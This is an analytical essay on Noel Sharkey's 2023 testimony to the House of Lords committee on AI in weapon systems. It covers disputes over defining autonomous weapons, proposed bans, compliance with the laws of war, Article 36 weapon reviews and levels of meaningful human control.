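# Noel Sharkey's 2023 evidence to the House of Lords on banning autonomous weapons

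## The witness, the committee and the hearing of 8 June 2023

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, has campaigned since 2007 against weapons that select their own targets. On 8 June 2023 he gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, which spent that year examining how the United Kingdom should develop, use and regulate such weapons. They are usually called autonomous weapon systems (AWS), defined as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. States dispute the exact wording of this definition, and the dispute has had practical consequences in Britain.

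At the end of the hearing, Baroness Hodgson of Abinger asked each witness for one recommendation to the government. Sharkey said that ministers should take the lead and accept the need for "a prohibition on very dangerous autonomous weapons systems", according to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The committee partly agreed with him in its report of 1 December 2023, *Proceed with Caution*. It asked for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapons system's life and told the government to lead by example in international talks. But according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, it left open whether those talks should end in a treaty or in non-binding measures, so it did not commit itself to a ban.

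### Sharkey's route to the subject

Sharkey came to arms control from engineering. In the early 2000s he worked on how a robot can determine its location, and on neural networks that let a robotic arm adapt when someone moves or replaces its sensors. Around 2005 he began to ask whether armed robots could be lawful or morally defensible. The University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* sets out his argument that a robot would have to tell combatants from non-combatants to fight lawfully, and that the robots of the day fell far short of that, despite what arms developers claimed.

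He first made the warning public in the Guardian in 2007. Two years later he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars from several disciplines, which he was chairing by the time of the hearing. In 2012 the group became one of the seven organisations behind the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose stated aim is a ban on fully autonomous weapons. By early 2021 the campaign had 172 member organisations in 65 countries. In a 2014 paper, Sharkey drew on sixty years of data about people supervising machines and recast autonomy as a question of what kind of supervision the human exercises.

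These details come from a case study that the university submitted to a national research assessment, which rewards universities for showing influence. The dates and posts it gives are probably accurate. Its larger claim, that evidence from Sharkey's research moved the issue up the United Nations agenda, warrants some caution, and the university itself partly credits two reports by a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings. By 2023, when the peers heard from him, Sharkey had publicly held his position on the issue for sixteen years.

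That position relies on international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, especially three of its rules. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. States wrote all three into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state to check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, a check called an Article 36 review.

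Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty under which states have restricted or banned particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in Geneva from 2014 to 2016, then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. Sharkey represented his committee at all of these meetings up to 2019. He told the peers in 2023 that ten years of campaigning at the UN had been "very depressing".

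### The quarrel over the old British definition

Sharkey had already testified to the Lords in 2017, at the invitation of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones. The committee was studying AI across the whole economy, and a few pages of its report covered weapons. The Ministry of Defence had just published guidance on unmanned aircraft, and two of its definitions became the main point of contention.

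The ministry distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop any, and did not expect them to exist for many years, if at all.

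The House of Lords' *AI in the UK* reported Sharkey's objection in April 2018 that the ministry had set the threshold so high that its definition was meaningless. He described the guidance as requiring a weapon to be "aware and show intention". This went somewhat further than the definition the committee reprinted, which does not mention awareness, though the peers themselves thought the words about understanding could imply some level of sentience. Sharkey told Army Technology that demanding awareness gave the impression that such weapons were "unlikely to exist for a long time, if ever".

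The ministry's scheme would class a drone as automated, not autonomous, even if it searched an area, matched sensor data to a stored profile and attacked without anyone approving the strike. This is because the drone follows rules without any understanding. Britain could therefore promise never to build autonomous weapons and still be free to buy it. The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, made the same point in *Lords AI committee*, saying the UK risked adopting weapons that lacked acceptable human control over targets but fell outside its own definition.

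Major Kitty McKendrick, then a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, was among those who defended the ministry's distinction. She told the 2017 inquiry that a system programmed to look for certain features and identify targets by them was acting predictably and was not genuinely autonomous. Her argument has some merit, since predictability is among the qualities commanders and lawyers most need in a weapon. But the ministry had defined "autonomous" in terms of understanding, and a machine that understands nothing can still be unpredictable.

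Sharkey did not want every weapon with automated functions to be called autonomous. He described a range that began with missiles such as the British Brimstone, which can change course but pursue a target chosen in advance. Next came the American Patriot system, which gives a person a short time to veto the machine's decision, and then weapons that seek out their own targets. When Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales cited the Israeli Harpy drone as an existing autonomous weapon, Sharkey disagreed, calling it a fairly simple computational system. He also complained that manufacturers played up their products' autonomy in marketing and played it down at the UN.

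The committee asked Sharkey for a comparison with other countries, and he sent definitions from Austria, France, the Holy See, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. The American definition covered any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". None of the eight required a machine to understand intent, and the peers correctly concluded that none was as demanding as Britain's. They were less justified in treating the other countries as sharing a single standard, because the definitions varied a good deal. France counted only weapons with no link of any kind to the chain of command, and Italy counted only those that made decisions using their own learning and rules, entirely beyond human control.

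In its conclusions, the House of Lords committee warned of "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". It recommended that the UK align its definition with the one other countries used, and that the government convene a panel of military and AI experts to agree new wording within eight months.

The UK Government replied in June 2018 that the ministry had "no plans to change the definition". It pointed out that the experts in Geneva had not yet agreed on one, and a minister gave Parliament the same reason in a later written answer. That reason barely addressed the committee's argument that Britain's unusual definition was itself hindering agreement there.

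By 2023 the ministry had dropped the wording that Sharkey criticised, but the government had not adopted the remedy the peers wanted, and the ministry had no working definition of AWS. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Lord Browne of Ladyton, a member of the 2023 committee, quoted the ministry's explanation that such terms "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation".

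### Why the Lords set up a second inquiry

The 2018 committee admitted that it had not examined weapons in the depth that only a full inquiry could provide. In the House of Lords' *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022), a peer regretted that such an inquiry had still not taken place. The chance for one came through the Lords' special inquiry committees. The House appoints four each year, and each spends about a year on one subject before reporting. Members propose subjects and the Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's committee work, chooses among them.

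On 7 December 2022 it picked AI in weapon systems from a list of twenty proposals. UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations and had been campaigning for a treaty, welcomed the new committee as the first in either House to concentrate on military AI. Drone Wars' *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports that Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 inquiry, suggested the topic. He also sat on the committee and questioned Sharkey for a second time.

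The House appointed the committee on 31 January 2023. Its chairman, Lord Lisvane, was a crossbencher, belonging to no party group, and a former Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official. Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* carried the call for evidence, which was open to experts and non-experts until 10 April. The committee wanted evidence on the ethics and practicalities of AWS, whether they might make wars escalate faster, and whether they could comply with IHL. It questioned 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions.

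A report from such a committee is not binding, but by convention the government replies in writing and the House then debates the report and the reply together. The UK Government responded to this committee's 36 conclusions and recommendations in *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* in February 2024, and Lord Lisvane opened the debate (House of Lords, 2024) on 19 April. Peers can therefore make a government state its reasons in public, but they cannot make it act on their recommendations, and it did not meet the eight-month deadline they set in 2018.

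### The hearing

Sharkey appeared by video link before thirteen members of the committee at 11.15 on a Thursday morning, in the inquiry's eighth evidence session. The two other witnesses attended in person. Richard Moyes, managing director of Article 36, had started out clearing landmines and now coordinated Stop Killer Robots, the campaign Sharkey's group had helped to found. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer and a research fellow at the University of Buckingham, had written a doctorate on the obstacles to deploying autonomous weapons and had co-chaired the London committee of Human Rights Watch until a couple of weeks earlier.

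All three witnesses were critics of autonomous weapons, and two belonged to the same campaign. They agreed far more often than they disagreed, but their agreement is weak evidence of the balance of expert opinion. The committee heard other views on other days. Ministry of Defence officials had already testified, and members put some of the officials' claims to the panel, including the assurance that Article 36 reviews would keep British weapons within the law.

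The session covered eleven questions, numbered 109 to 119. After the introductions, Lord Grocott asked for a definition of AWS and examples already in use. Members then asked what AI adds to the dangers of a weapon, whether existing law and weapon reviews were adequate, how far the UK was leading internationally, and how to write rules that would still work as technology changed. Time was short throughout. Sharkey broke off one answer, saying he could go on for hours, and Lord Lisvane ended by more or less apologising for "cruel time constraints".

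The hearing was hurried, and this affected the evidence. Sharkey said that only about twelve nations were capable of carrying out Article 36 reviews. Minutes later Lord Browne said that eight appeared to conduct them. The figures may both be right, since a nation can be capable of reviews without conducting them, but nobody asked where either figure came from. The text is also a record of speech, and although the House labels it a corrected transcript, it still carries the standard warning that members and witnesses have had no opportunity to correct it, so readers should not rely too heavily on its exact wording.

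Sharkey's long answers were about which weapons exist and what machines cannot do under the laws of war. He made two brief points on international regulation and left the detail to Moyes, who he said had "a very good answer". On domestic regulation he said only "I agree". Moyes therefore made most of the detailed case for new treaty rules that the committee heard that morning.

The same difference shows in the replies to Baroness Hodgson's closing question. Walker said he would listen to Richard Moyes. Moyes wanted the UK to join a resolution on autonomous weapons that he expected at the UN General Assembly in October, a diplomatic step the government could take without accepting any particular rule. Sharkey agreed with Moyes but also asked for an admission in principle that some of these weapons should be illegal. He did not say there which weapons he counted as "very dangerous", though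 he had tried to at the start of the session, when Lord Grocott pressed the witnesses to name a piece of kit they would ban.

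## Which weapons Sharkey wanted banned, and how the committee defined them

Lord Grocott asked the witnesses to define AWS because any international agreement would need a definition. He also asked for current examples because so much of the evidence had been about hypotheticals. He was still unclear after the first answers and, according to the House of Lords transcript, pressed Moyes and Sharkey to name "a piece of kit at the moment, that is unacceptable", or one they hoped would become unacceptable.

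Sharkey defined an autonomous weapons system (AWS) as a weapon that, once activated, "can select targets and kill them without further human supervision". He took this from the one-line US definition and said that most states now used something similar. He was concerned with the critical functions of identifying and attacking a target, rather than with the many military machines that merely steer themselves, and above all with the "delegation of the decision to kill".

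The American definition covers weapons that select and attack targets of any kind, whereas Sharkey spoke of killing. A gun that shoots down an incoming missile, for example, attacks a target without killing anybody, so it fits the American definition but arguably not Sharkey's.

### Where Sharkey drew the line

Sharkey used the term SARMO for weapons that "sense and react to military objects". His examples were Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles, and Iron Dome, the Israeli system that intercepts rockets. He accepted such weapons as a necessary defence, though he noted they had "gone wrong at times". He gave no example, but in a well-known incident during the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a decoy cloud released by the battleship Missouri and hit the Missouri.

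Sharkey used MANTIS, a German gun system that protects bases from mortar fire, to explain the limits of the category of weapons he wanted banned. Its radar picks up a shell in flight, a computer calculates the shell's path, and the guns fire at the point it is about to reach. Nobody needs to check for civilians at the target, because the target is a mortar shell in mid-air. Sharkey called this use "okay" and said "we need that protection".

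MANTIS's computer can also trace a shell's path back to where the mortar stood, a use Sharkey said he had found in the manufacturer's small print. The only further step would be to pass the coordinates to a rocket launcher and let it fire without anyone checking them. The radar track shows where the shell came from but not what is around it. The mortar might have been in the middle of a village, and its crew might have left. Sharkey said that firing back in this way would be indiscriminate, and that a MANTIS with this extension "would be in the realm of an autonomous weapon".

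Sharkey added that last step himself. By his account, the manufacturer mentions locating the launch point, which armies have done by radar for decades, usually so that an officer can decide whether to shell it. His example therefore does not show that anyone has sold or fielded a MANTIS that returns fire by itself. It still shows that a rule based only on the degree of autonomy could not separate the two uses, because the radar and computer are the same in both and the machine could act with the same independence. The uses differ in what the weapon fires at and whether a person should check the target first.

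Sharkey placed loitering munitions that home in on radar between these two uses, calling them a "cusp weapon". A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it detects a suitable target, then dives into it. The target is an object, as with Phalanx, but whoever launches the munition assumes that the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery. Sharkey pointed out that it could be "on top of a hospital roof". He said such weapons were "not entirely discriminatory", meaning that they do not reliably distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, but he did not say whether a ban should cover them. In 2017 he had declined to call the Harpy, the best-known weapon of this type, autonomous, so his view seems to have hardened somewhat.

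### The weapons he said were in use

Sharkey's survey of current weapons was the weakest part of his evidence, partly because it included equipment that never entered service. He described REDOWL, a sniper detector that locates a shot by its sound, and said nobody had deployed it because it would also fire at ricochets and perhaps at friendly soldiers shooting back. He called the X-47B an American fighter jet, but it was an experimental aircraft that the US Navy never adopted.

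Sharkey said that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, was "apparently fully autonomous". He believed it had been tested in Syria and Turkey, but added that "we have no real evidence for this as yet". The best-known evidence about the Kargu-2 comes from a UN panel of experts on Libya, which reported in 2021 that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating fighters the year before. The panel described the weapon as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets in that fighting or killed anybody. Sharkey was right to hedge, because the report shows only what the weapon was said to be able to do.

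He was more definite about Russia, saying that the arms company Kalashnikov had for several years openly tested a targeting system that learned to recognise targets and fired directly on them. He said the company advertised that two drones in use in Ukraine, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet, had this system. But this was a manufacturer's publicity, and Sharkey had complained in 2017 that manufacturers exaggerated autonomy in their marketing. He also said Ukraine's Bayraktar drone was supposed to have fully autonomous modes. It can take off and fly by itself, but a crew on the ground chooses its targets.

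Later reporting gives good reason to doubt that any of these drones was choosing its own targets on a large scale in 2023. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until the summer of 2026 both armies used machine vision at scale only in the final stage of an attack, when the software locked on to a target that an operator had chosen.

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of the drone that killed them and of others of the same type, and found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The examined drones contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each, and the one from the fatal strike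 held terrain images for navigation and code for recognising certain kinds of target. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

The evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The evidence is still much stronger than anything Sharkey could offer in 2023. Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, and Meduza had found no reports of deaths from them by late August.

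The strike is also a hard case for Sharkey's definition. Investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks out an object there, such as a propane tank. If so, a person chose the site and a machine chose the aim point, and it is debatable which of them decided to kill. A rule against machines that target people also might not cover a drone trained to recognise propane tanks, even when its attack kills three people.

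### Moyes's two bans

Moyes told Lord Grocott that he wanted to prohibit two kinds of AWS, including those that target people, and regulate the rest. He defined AWS as weapons that a commander puts into operation in an area and that apply force when their sensors detect something matching a stored target profile. Missile defences work this way, so Moyes counted them as AWS, whereas Sharkey had set them apart. But Moyes thought that people already controlled them effectively.

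His first ban would cover systems that nobody can use with meaningful human control. His examples were a weapon that keeps learning new target profiles after activation and a weapon whose user cannot limit how long or over what area it operates. He was "not sure that there are any straightforwardly now". The nearest was the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition that can search an area for a long time, which he considered borderline. He was concerned that users become less able to predict what a weapon will do as its search gets longer and wider and its target profiles more complex.

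The second ban would cover systems that target people. Moyes gave the example of the sentry guns on the Korean border, which can do this autonomously, although he said no one was using them in that mode. Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked whether he would still hold this view if North Korea built an identical gun. Moyes said he would, because it is dehumanising to reduce people to points of data and process them for death. He accepted that there was a military case for such weapons, as there had been for anti-personnel mines.

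Lord Sarfraz then asked whether AI could make a landmine smarter and safer. Moyes replied that states had heard and rejected similar arguments when they negotiated the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. His second ban would therefore apply no matter how accurate the machines became, which makes it harder to accept for anyone who thinks better targeting would save civilians.

Lord Grocott asked for an example of a piece of kit, but neither Sharkey nor Moyes named a weapon in service that he would ban as its owners currently used it. Moyes more or less admitted this and argued that it was easier to set a limit before states adopted such weapons than to make states give them up later. Sharkey's clearest example was a MANTIS with an addition that apparently nobody has built.

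Moyes supplied two tests that a treaty could use, but Sharkey's closing request for a ban on "very dangerous" AWS contains no such test. He might have meant every weapon to which someone has delegated the decision to kill, since he considered all of these dangerous. He might also have meant only the worst of them, in which case a radar-seeking munition could remain legal. His examples put missile defence and automatic return fire on opposite sides of the line, but much existing technology lies between them. He was, however, answering a question that Lord Lisvane had introduced as one designed for a one-sentence answer.

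States have been slow to take up Moyes's second ban. The draft under discussion in Geneva still lacked it in January 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for it to be added. The organisation also complained that the draft's existing prohibitions largely repeated the laws of war.

### The committee's two definitions

The committee had heard conflicting advice on whether defining autonomous weapons was worthwhile. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Professor Noam Lubell argued that it would be better to agree principles and rules for whatever systems armed forces use, "regardless of how we define them". Others thought the lack of a definition was harming Britain. Professor Christian Enemark told a later session that the government showed a "palpable, discernible awkwardness" about the term AWS and preferred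 to talk about AI-enabled weapons. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, recommended a definition aligned with those of key partners such as the United States.

UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) quotes the Ministry of Defence's warning to the inquiry that an overly narrow definition "could become quickly outdated" and might hinder international discussions. But the committee saw "no good reason" why the UK could not adopt flexible wording that did not depend on any particular technology, as other states and organisations had done. It concluded that the lack of a definition made it harder for the UK to form meaningful policy and to take a full part in international talks.

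The committee therefore asked the government to adopt two definitions "without further delay". It defined fully autonomous weapon systems as those that, once activated, can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by an operator. Partially autonomous systems have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in critical functions such as identifying, intercepting and engaging a target.

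On an ordinary reading of the committee's wording, Phalanx is fully autonomous. Once its crew has switched it to automatic mode, it finds, chooses and fires at targets without them, and its shells can kill. But the wording is unclear enough that a lawyer could argue "lethal force" means force against people, which would make Phalanx only partially autonomous because a missile has nobody on board.

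The same doubt applies to MANTIS when it shoots at shells. If it fired back at the launch point without anyone's approval, it would be fully autonomous on either reading. If it only located the mortar and an officer did the firing, it would probably be partially autonomous, because it would still identify a target.

So the first definition may put a weapon that Sharkey accepted in the same class as one he wanted to outlaw. This matters less than it may seem, because the committee wanted to prohibit systems that could not comply with IHL rather than draw up a list of banned weapons, and a fully autonomous system might comply. The phrase "varying degrees" in the second definition has no lower limit, so the definition could cover a great many modern guided missiles. A category that broad gives officials little guidance.

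Under the committee's first definition, ministers would also have had to explain why Phalanx, which the Royal Navy has on its ships, did not count as fully autonomous. In an earlier written answer, published by UK Parliament, the ministry had stated that the UK "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems" and had no intention of developing them. The same answer promised human involvement "when deploying autonomous weapon systems", but it explained neither term.

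### The government's refusal

The UK Government, in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), rejected both definitions and said it did not intend to adopt any official definition "at this time". The main reason it gave was that people in the debate about these weapons tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. Ministers accepted that the committee did not intend this, but they regarded this prospect as a threat to British defence "at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine and the likely behaviour of other adversaries.

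This was the government's third reason in six years, after the lack of agreement in Geneva and the risk that a definition would go out of date. The 2024 reason is probably the most candid, but it is not very convincing, because the United States has had an official definition since 2012 and has resisted a ban throughout.

The government's better objection was that the committee's definitions describe what a system could do and ignore the controls on it. A ban built on them could catch "even systems prevented from displaying any autonomous behaviour in practice". Phalanx is an example, since it "can" fire by itself even when its crew keeps it under manual control. A treaty that prohibited everything in the committee's first category might well ban ship defences that Sharkey and Moyes both wanted to keep. But this is an argument against using the definition as a ban, which the committee had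 not proposed. Moyes had shown that it was possible to define AWS broadly and prohibit only some of them.

Peers were divided when they debated the reply. Earl Attlee said he was "relaxed" about the ministry's reluctance, because a definition might exclude unanticipated developments. Another speaker thought the lack of a definition must make conversations with partners, including industry, harder. A third said that complexity "should not be a refuge but a rebuke", and pointed out that the committee had been willing to accept a provisional definition, which ministers could change as the technology changed.

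The government appears not to have adopted a definition of AWS since then, although its interest in the technology has grown. It plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026).

Britain has, however, taken part in writing an international description. The United Kingdom (2025) praised the "rolling text", a draft that the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva was revising. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by Aurel Sari, reports that the group agreed its wording by consensus on 4 September 2026. The wording describes a lethal AWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with resulting loss of life and without the operator intervening.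 Because the group works by consensus, Britain must at least have chosen not to block this wording, which falls well short of adopting it as national policy.

The new wording is close to the committee's first definition. Both depend on what a system can do, a feature the government objected to in 2024. The new wording's reference to loss of life brings it closer to Sharkey's "kill", and might exclude a weapon that can hit only missiles or shells.

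Sari also sees a problem with how much equipment the description covers. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination" of parts, but the final version requires only that they operate together, so sensors and computers that are not themselves weapons might count as parts of one. On that reading, a MANTIS radar that passed a mortar's position to a separate, automatic rocket launcher could belong to a lethal AWS and might need an Article 36 review, even if MANTIS's own guns only ever fired at shells.

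## Whether autonomous weapons can obey the laws of war, and what human control must add

Sharkey's legal case against autonomous weapons rested on a claim about machine learning. Lord Clement-Jones reminded the panel that an earlier witness had called AI "simply applied statistics", and asked what there was to worry about. Sharkey had no objection to the description. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems* (2023), the transcript of the hearing, he makes it the start of his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

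1. Today's AI is statistical pattern recognition. Training adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit a set of examples.
2. A weapon has to learn away from the battlefield. Training can take millions of attempts, and far too many people would die if it happened in combat.
3. Developers then test the program on examples it has not met before, but these come from the same domain, as when a chess program plays new games under the same rules.
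4. Battlefields produce situations that nobody anticipated, "possibly an infinite number" of them, including tricks by an enemy who wants to fool the machine.
5. So nobody can guarantee that the weapon will comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution.
6. Testing cannot supply the guarantee. Simulations do not reveal how the weapon will behave in battle, especially against other military systems, and no formal method of testing autonomous weapons exists or is in prospect.

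Eleven years earlier, Sharkey's *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* had used the laws of war to call for a ban on "autonomous lethal targeting by free-ranging robots".

Sharkey gave the peers the example of US marines in Afghanistan who had caught some insurgents in an alleyway. The marines raised their guns, then noticed that the men were carrying a coffin. They lowered the guns, took off their helmets, bowed their heads and let the men pass. He thought an autonomous weapon "would probably have just killed them all". A developer could train the next version to spare people carrying coffins, but then, he said, "all insurgents would be carrying coffins".

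That last remark is the most useful part of the example, because any rule that spares people based on something a camera can see gives the enemy an easy disguise. The designer must then choose between a weapon that is easy to fool and one that may kill mourners. A fake funeral would fool soldiers too, but after one or two they would probably start checking coffins. The weapon would keep applying its rule until somebody noticed the problem and retrained it.

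The example is weaker as evidence about the law. Insurgents do not gain legal protection by carrying a coffin, so if the marines were right about who these men were, they could probably have fired lawfully. A weapon that spared too many coffin-bearers would be ineffective, but it would not break the law. Sharkey's point would have been stronger if the marines had mistaken villagers for insurgents, because the coffin would then have been a clue that the men were civilians.

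### Whether a guarantee is the right standard

No army can guarantee that its soldiers will obey the law, and the law does not require one to. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so an honest mistake does not necessarily violate it.

Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then working for the technology company Fujitsu, had proposed a different test, according to the House of Lords transcript of 20 April 2023. He would measure how often people wrongly shoot or wrongly hold their fire in a given scenario, then test the machine in the same scenario. If the machine made fewer errors of both kinds, he said, "it would be unethical not to delegate authority to those machines". He could imagine a grieving parent suing the ministry for not delegating that authority.

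In a House of Lords session on 22 June, General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, complained that people often compare new technology "with perfection rather than with the current reality". He thought AI might eventually distinguish between targets better than humans do. But he said that complying with the law currently required human control, because the machines could still make mistakes.

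In the House of Lords transcript of 30 March, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said the benefits military planners expect include greater precision than unguided artillery, which would allow smaller warheads and might spare civilians. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office told the same session that nobody had yet demonstrated such gains. Computer Weekly's *Lords AI weapons committee holds first evidence session* reports a related warning to the peers not to conflate the potential benefits of military AI with better compliance with the law.

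Dear's comparison is a better standard than Sharkey's guarantee, but the third and fourth steps of Sharkey's argument are a problem for it. An error rate from a simulator is informative only about battles that resemble the simulation. Professor Dame Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow made much the same point in the House of Lords session of 25 May, saying that an AI component's behaviour depends on how its training data relate to the test data and to what it meets in real life. Sharkey's argument would have been harder to rebut if he had made the more modest claim that nobody can yet reliably estimate how often an autonomous weapon will err in a real war.

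Proportionality poses a separate problem. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who has worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, pointed out in the House of Lords session of 29 June that judging it requires knowing the military value of an attack. That value depends on the commander's wider plan, which a weapon cannot work out from images of a street. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on human-machine teams, had suggested "prior control", in which a person anticipates possible events and gives the machine instructions for each. This could work if the battle goes roughly as expected. But suppose a commander decides in the morning that destroying a bridge justifies some risk to the houses beside it. If the enemy has crossed by noon, the instruction is out of date, and the weapon may not detect the change.

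### What has changed since 2023

Sharkey told the peers he did not know where the training examples for warfare would come from. The war in Ukraine has since supplied an enormous amount of drone footage, and developers train targeting software on it, which weakens the second step of his argument. But the footage comes mostly from one war, and it probably shows what drones hit better than it shows whether they should have hit it.

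AI has also improved, and the best models can now solve problems well outside what their developers specifically prepared them for. One of them could probably recognise the funeral in the alleyway and explain why soldiers might hold their fire. Sharkey's prediction that a machine would simply kill everyone is therefore no longer reliable for the best systems. It is still plausible for cheap drone computers that have code for recognising a few kinds of target, such as the computers in the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia.

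Sharkey's points about deception and testing have held up better. Walker told the peers that changing less than half a per cent of a picture could make a program mistake a banana for a pineapple, and that he might defeat a tank detector by painting the turret pink. Newer models are harder to fool this simply, but an enemy will keep looking for ways that work. Ovink said in 2023 that it was unclear whether anyone had a proven method for testing systems that can respond differently to the same test. Developers now test far more extensively, but they still cannot prove how such a system will behave in every situation it might meet.

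### What the law asks of people, and who checks

Sharkey also said that Additional Protocol I did not refer to "humans doing this or humans doing that", because in 1977 everyone took human control for granted. He was only partly right, because Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people.

The protocol leaves open how close to the strike the human decision must come. Suppose an officer launches a drone that searches a district for two hours and destroys four vehicles. If the launch counts as the attack, the officer decided on it, but if each strike counts as a separate attack, it is much less clear that anyone decided on any of them.

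Tsvetelina Van Benthem, an international law researcher at Oxford who testified alongside Deverell, told the House of Lords committee that "human control" was not a specific term in the law of armed conflict. She thought it better to work through the existing obligations one by one than to look for an overarching requirement that might not exist. McFarland argues in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that the law sets no particular degree of intervention, but that those obligations require people to be able to intervene enough to meet whatever duties they normally have in an operation. Sharkey's concern therefore has some basis in existing law, though this does not mean that a person must approve every shot.

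Article 36 reviews are supposed to catch unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. Sharkey supported the reviews but thought it "almost impossible" to apply them to an autonomous weapon. A reviewer can measure the force of a bomb, but the legality of an autonomous weapon depends largely on what it selects as a target. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the House of Lords committee that after enough updates a weapon was no longer the one that had passed its review. This is a problem for Deverell's hope that frequent software updates would keep weapons suited to changing conditions. Walker raised the practical problem that a commander might not know whether a machine behind a hill had received the latest update.

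Few states seem to carry out reviews. Lord Browne's figure of eight was out of about 174 countries that he thought had signed up to Article 36. Neither his figure nor Sharkey's twelve is a complete count, because the article does not oblige states to publish their reviews and outsiders can count only those known to have a process. Lord Browne said that Britain and France conducted reviews but published nothing about them. Moyes added that such secrecy prevented states from developing shared standards, and that even a good review could only apply the existing law, which he considered too vague.

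### Sharkey's five levels of control

At the hearing, the argument for "meaningful human control" came mainly from Moyes and Walker. Moyes wanted users to understand what would trigger a weapon and to be able to limit where and for how long it operated. Walker wanted commanders to have a positive duty to know what was happening at the target. Moyes had helped develop the idea years before. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, started from the premise that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without human control. They added that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates they should, without real awareness of the situation, is not in control either.

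Sharkey had tried to say more exactly what sort of supervision would be enough. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a paper for the Geneva talks, divided it into five levels:

| Level | What the person and the program do | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
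| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

He based these verdicts on psychology. People reason quickly and automatically in routine tasks, and slowly and deliberately when they have enough time and attention. When they reason quickly, they suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. Someone watching a screen may mistake a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. Quick reasoning also leads people to accept what a computer suggests, a tendency known as automation bias.

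Sharkey's evidence against Level 3 was an experiment by the engineer M.L. Cummings on people supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. His evidence against Level 4 was that American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. (He gave the year as 2004.) Nolan told the peers that a week before she testified, ChatGPT had criticised her code and she had accepted its change, which introduced a bug. She said that people are especially bad at supervising machines that are usually right.

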